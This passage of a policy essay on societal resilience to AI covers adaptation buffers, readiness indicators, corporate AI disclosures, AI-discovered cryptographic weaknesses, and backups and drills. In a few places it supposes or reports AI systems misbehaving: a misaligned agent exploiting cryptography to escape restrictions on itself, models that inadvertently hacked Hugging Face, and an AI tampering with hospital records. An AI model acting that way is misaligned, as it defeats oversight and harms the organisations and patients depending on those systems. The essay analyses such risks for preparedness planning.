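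In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner discusses when to act. After one company builds a model with a dangerous ability, some time passes before the ability becomes cheap and widely available. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", because people then know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In that time, a government could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, and software makers could use the best models to strengthen widely used programs. The government could also prepare for biological attacks by stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring.

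Toner thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation permanently would fail and would threaten people's freedom. A capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop within a couple of years, so officials would have to watch more and more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even controlling nuclear weapons has been enormously expensive, and that the controls were enforceable partly because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

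Toner does favour temporary restrictions, which lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people start earlier. OpenAI created a short buffer in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first.

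The proposal is meant only for misuse. Toner is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that try to take control, since nobody has experience with machines more capable than humans. There may also be no buffer, because a misaligned system could act as soon as its developer has built it, whereas a criminal has to wait until the ability spreads.

### Scoring a country's readiness

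A government has to know where it is weak to use a buffer well. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring these weaknesses with three groups of indicators, and tries the method on Australia using public data. The trial covered AI misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical or biological attacks.

| Group | What it covers | Examples from Australia |
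|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; 30.5% of businesses with at least 10 employees had suffered cyberattacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | A national cyber response centre open day and night; two of six hospitals surveyed in Queensland had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year |
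| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term | 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024; no rule makes sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders |

Gandhi and colleagues found the results hard to interpret because they had neither defined how resilient a country ought to be nor scored other countries for comparison. For example, an international cybersecurity index puts Australia in its top tier, as a role model, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required standard. A minister could cite the index to justify doing nothing, or the 15% figure to demand an emergency budget. Gandhi and colleagues conclude only that Australia may be able to improve in four areas, including medical stockpiles and the supply of cybersecurity staff.

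The groups also overlap. Hospital beds count as a sign of vulnerability, but they could equally count as coping capacity, because patients need them straight after an attack. One entry is the B minus that Anthropic's Claude gave Australia's plan for chemical and biological incidents, and it is unclear how a minister should interpret that grade. Indices of social vulnerability have a mixed record even for hurricanes, and Gandhi and colleagues describe their own choice of indicators as only indicative.

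The trial covers only hazards in which people use AI to attack. It leaves out loss of control over AI because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to say what a prepared society would look like. The framework for measuring a society's preparedness therefore still begins with a list of hazards.

A planner could avoid part of the baseline problem by setting a practical test, such as whether a hospital can treat its patients for three days without its computers. That test has a clear answer and doesn't require a comparison with hospitals in Norway.

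### Can company reports measure exposure?

National scores also don't show which companies depend on AI, or how many depend on the same supplier. In October 2026 Jaworski tested whether annual reports could show this, with funding from UK AISI's societal resilience team. British companies have to describe their main risks in these reports, so the information is public and appears every year.

A program searched the reports of 1,362 listed companies for terms connected with AI and extracted 24,189 passages. A language model then marked whether each passage described the company's use of AI, a risk from AI, a supplier or an actual harm. For 474 passages, the researchers compared the model's markings with labels that one person had assigned and then revised after seeing where the model disagreed. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, and 82% of the passages it marked as risk were about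 risk. It was much less reliable at identifying the kind of risk.

The method can track trends, such as the steep rise since 2020 in the share of reports that mention AI as a risk. It measures exposure poorly, because fewer than a fifth of the 2025 reports mentioned any supplier of AI. Among those that did, 98 named Microsoft, 47 Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI, which suggests that many companies could fail together if one supplier did.

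It is also hard to interpret a company's failure to mention AI as a risk. Of 20 reports from companies that run data infrastructure, 18 did not mention AI as a risk, although 55% described using it. Only 6.4% of reports from AIM, London's market for smaller companies, mentioned AI as a risk, compared with 57.8% from the main market. Small companies may be less exposed, less aware of the danger or subject to lighter reporting rules. The study warns that "Disclosure is not exposure". When people checked the seven reports that the model had flagged for actual harm, only four described a real incident caused by AI.

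Planners would learn more from an inventory listing the AI systems each hospital or bank runs, who supplies them, and what stops working if they fail. It would have to include public hospitals, which a study of listed companies leaves out. An inventory costs far more than reading documents, which is probably why few countries have one for AI. The US government has recently asked for a similar inventory of cryptography.

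### Two plans for weakened cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each company's tests of unreleased AI models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies had already told the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government has said whether the findings break the algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

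This discovery has no obvious place in the three-way division, because the models did what the researchers wanted and nobody has reported any harm. Using the mathematics to exploit the same weakness would be misuse if a thief did it to rob a bank, and misalignment if an AI agent did it to get past a restriction on its own behaviour.

One plan is to limit the hazard by keeping the methods secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop such attacks. These steps are quick, and they protect even organisations that have never heard of the problem. But they work only until somebody else makes the same discovery. Two companies working separately have found weaknesses, and they point out that laboratories outside America are doing research too.

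Secrecy also makes defence harder, because people don't know what to replace. In *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advises organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. These methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. Johnson says the lack of detail led to rumours that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

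The other plan is to remove the vulnerability by replacing the cryptography. The US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their joint findings do not affect these standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch, list the public-key algorithms they use, and decide what to do about equipment they can't update. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch.

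Once a bank has replaced a weak cryptographic method everywhere, nobody can exploit that weakness against its new messages, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government, a misaligned AI system or the owner of a quantum computer. The bank can make this change without knowing who would attack, but it has to know which mathematics is weak. Planners therefore still have to understand how an attack would work, even if they can ignore the attacker's motives.

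| | Keep the methods secret | Replace the cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on | The hazard | Vulnerability |
| Who does the work | A few AI companies and the government | Nearly everyone who runs encrypted systems |
| Time needed | Days or weeks | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027; US federal agencies have until 2030 |
| Fails if | Somebody else finds or steals the methods | The new methods are weak too, or the change comes too late |
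| Messages already intercepted | Protected while the secret lasts | Not protected |

The new methods may also have weaknesses. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Otto reports that the company sees no practical way to break them but is "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though it affected no system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI learned to find such flaws at nearly the best possible time, because organisations are still choosing their new methods. The exception, he says, would be if AI defeated all the mathematical problems cryptographers rely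 on.

For this reason, security specialists now recommend "crypto-agility", the ability to find and replace cryptography quickly whenever it fails. A bank that has this ability can recover from the next discovery as well as this one, which is closer to what disaster researchers mean by capacity.

Replacing cryptography also can't protect messages that have already been collected. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that, according to the National Security Agency, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. If a spy records a diplomat's message in 2026 and learns how to read it in 2028, changing the embassy's systems in 2027 won't protect that message. Keeping the methods secret might help, because the message may have lost its importance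 by the time anyone can read it. The two plans therefore work best together, with secrecy providing Toner's buffer and organisations using that time to replace their cryptography.

### Backups, drills and warning systems

For some AI failures, there will be no ready-made replacement like the post-quantum standards. In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, which draws on a background in ecology, Maharaj (2025) assumes that AI disasters will happen and lists ways to prepare, including people who can take over from AI systems, places and online spaces free of AI, warning systems, drills, and rules for quarantining dangerous systems. Maharaj prefers measures that work at several scales at once. For example, a ward, a hospital and a country can each have a backup, so the failure of one backup need not leave everyone helpless.

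Maharaj doubts that people will be willing to use off switches without such backups. Backups also carry little risk. Research on alignment or on testing models can make AI more capable or help somebody build a more harmful system, but training nurses to work on paper doesn't help an attacker. The talk lists possible measures but gives no costs and no evidence about which work best.

Drills would provide some of the missing evidence. Quarantelli counts them as part of planning and warns that communities sometimes think they are prepared merely because they have a document. He also cites a 1990 fire in Canada that brought 346 organisations to the scene. A hospital's drill should therefore include its software supplier and the neighbouring hospitals that would receive its patients. Drills could also show which critical infrastructure most needs the strengthening that the *International AI Safety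 Report 2026* describes.

### Objections to relying on resilience

Resilience can shift the cost of AI risks onto the people exposed to them. If a developer releases a model that makes hacking easier, thousands of hospitals have to pay for better security. Experts in the Delphi study rated the people affected by AI as highly vulnerable but mostly not responsible for reducing the risks. Chris Hickman, of the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that replacing cryptography would be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organisations short of money and staff. The shift in cost is a strong objection to leaving hospitals to pay, but a weaker one to protecting them, because a government could pay for the work from general taxes or a levy on AI developers.

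A related worry is that talk of resilience excuses developers. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure such as hospitals and water treatment plants (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the letter followed several breaches involving advanced models. In one breach, in July, OpenAI's models had inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner. A hospital manager might reasonably ask why the companies that created the hazard were telling others to prepare for it quickly.

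The warning can still be correct, and a hospital that ignored it out of resentment would endanger its patients. Preparation also doesn't cancel anyone's duties. A town that builds flood walls can still sue the owner of a dam that bursts. The greater danger is that a government that has paid for backups may feel less need to regulate developers. Legislators can reduce that danger by dealing with backups and the regulation of developers in separate laws, so that progress on one doesn't count as progress on the other.

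Resilience may also come too late. If the August letter was right, organisations had months, yet US federal agencies have until 2030 to replace their cryptography. Toner concedes that attacks may do enormous damage anyway, either because AI advances too quickly or because infrastructure proves too hard to improve. But some measures take much less time than others. A hospital can practise working on paper within weeks, while replacing every device that uses weak cryptography may take years. Late work can still help if each hospital that finishes is safer than before, though it can't protect a secret that somebody has already read.

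Finally, people who feel protected may take more risks. Quarantelli cites officials who keep evacuees on a flood plain during recovery, which makes it harder to ban living there. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that, under their framework, an AI system with some ability to carry out cyberattacks might deserve less priority in a country resilient to them. Bernardi and colleagues likewise see adaptation as a way to release more models openly.

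The invented hospitals show how this could go wrong. Halving the share of attacked hospitals that lost service cut outages from 20 to 10. But if a developer then releases a model that doubles the number of successful attacks, there will be 20 again:

400 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 20 outages

Society might accept that exchange if the model also does a lot of good. The decision is harder to defend when the outages affect people who don't get the benefits. Anyone in the world can download an open model, so a developer who releases one because Australia is well prepared also releases it in countries that are not. Developers who use resilience scores to decide whether to release a model should look at the least prepared country it will reach.

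### Measures that still depend on the cause

Even a planner who starts from vulnerability will need to know the cause for some purposes:

- **Deterrence.** Threats are worth making only if the cause is somebody who might respond to them, such as a criminal.
- **Sharing information.** After a faulty update, the supplier should tell every customer at once what went wrong. After the discovery of a new method of attack, it may be better to tell only those who can repair the weakness. The same problem affects inventories. A public list of hospitals without backups would put useful pressure on their managers, but criminals could use it to choose targets.
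- **The design of backups.** A second copy on the same network may be enough if a disk fails. A criminal could delete both copies, so hospitals need one that is disconnected. If the hospital suspects its AI system of tampering with the records, it should not use the same system to check the restored copy.
- **Decoys.** The false documents that Bernardi and colleagues suggest work only against a thief. In an accident, they might mislead the company's own staff.
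- **Paying for the damage.** A levy on all AI developers requires no finding about any one incident. A court that orders one company to compensate patients has to establish what that company did.

When a hospital's records vanish, staff can switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere before anyone knows why. They need to know more before they reconnect the system. If a disk broke, they can restore the backup that afternoon, but if an attacker is still inside the network, the hospital may lose the records again.
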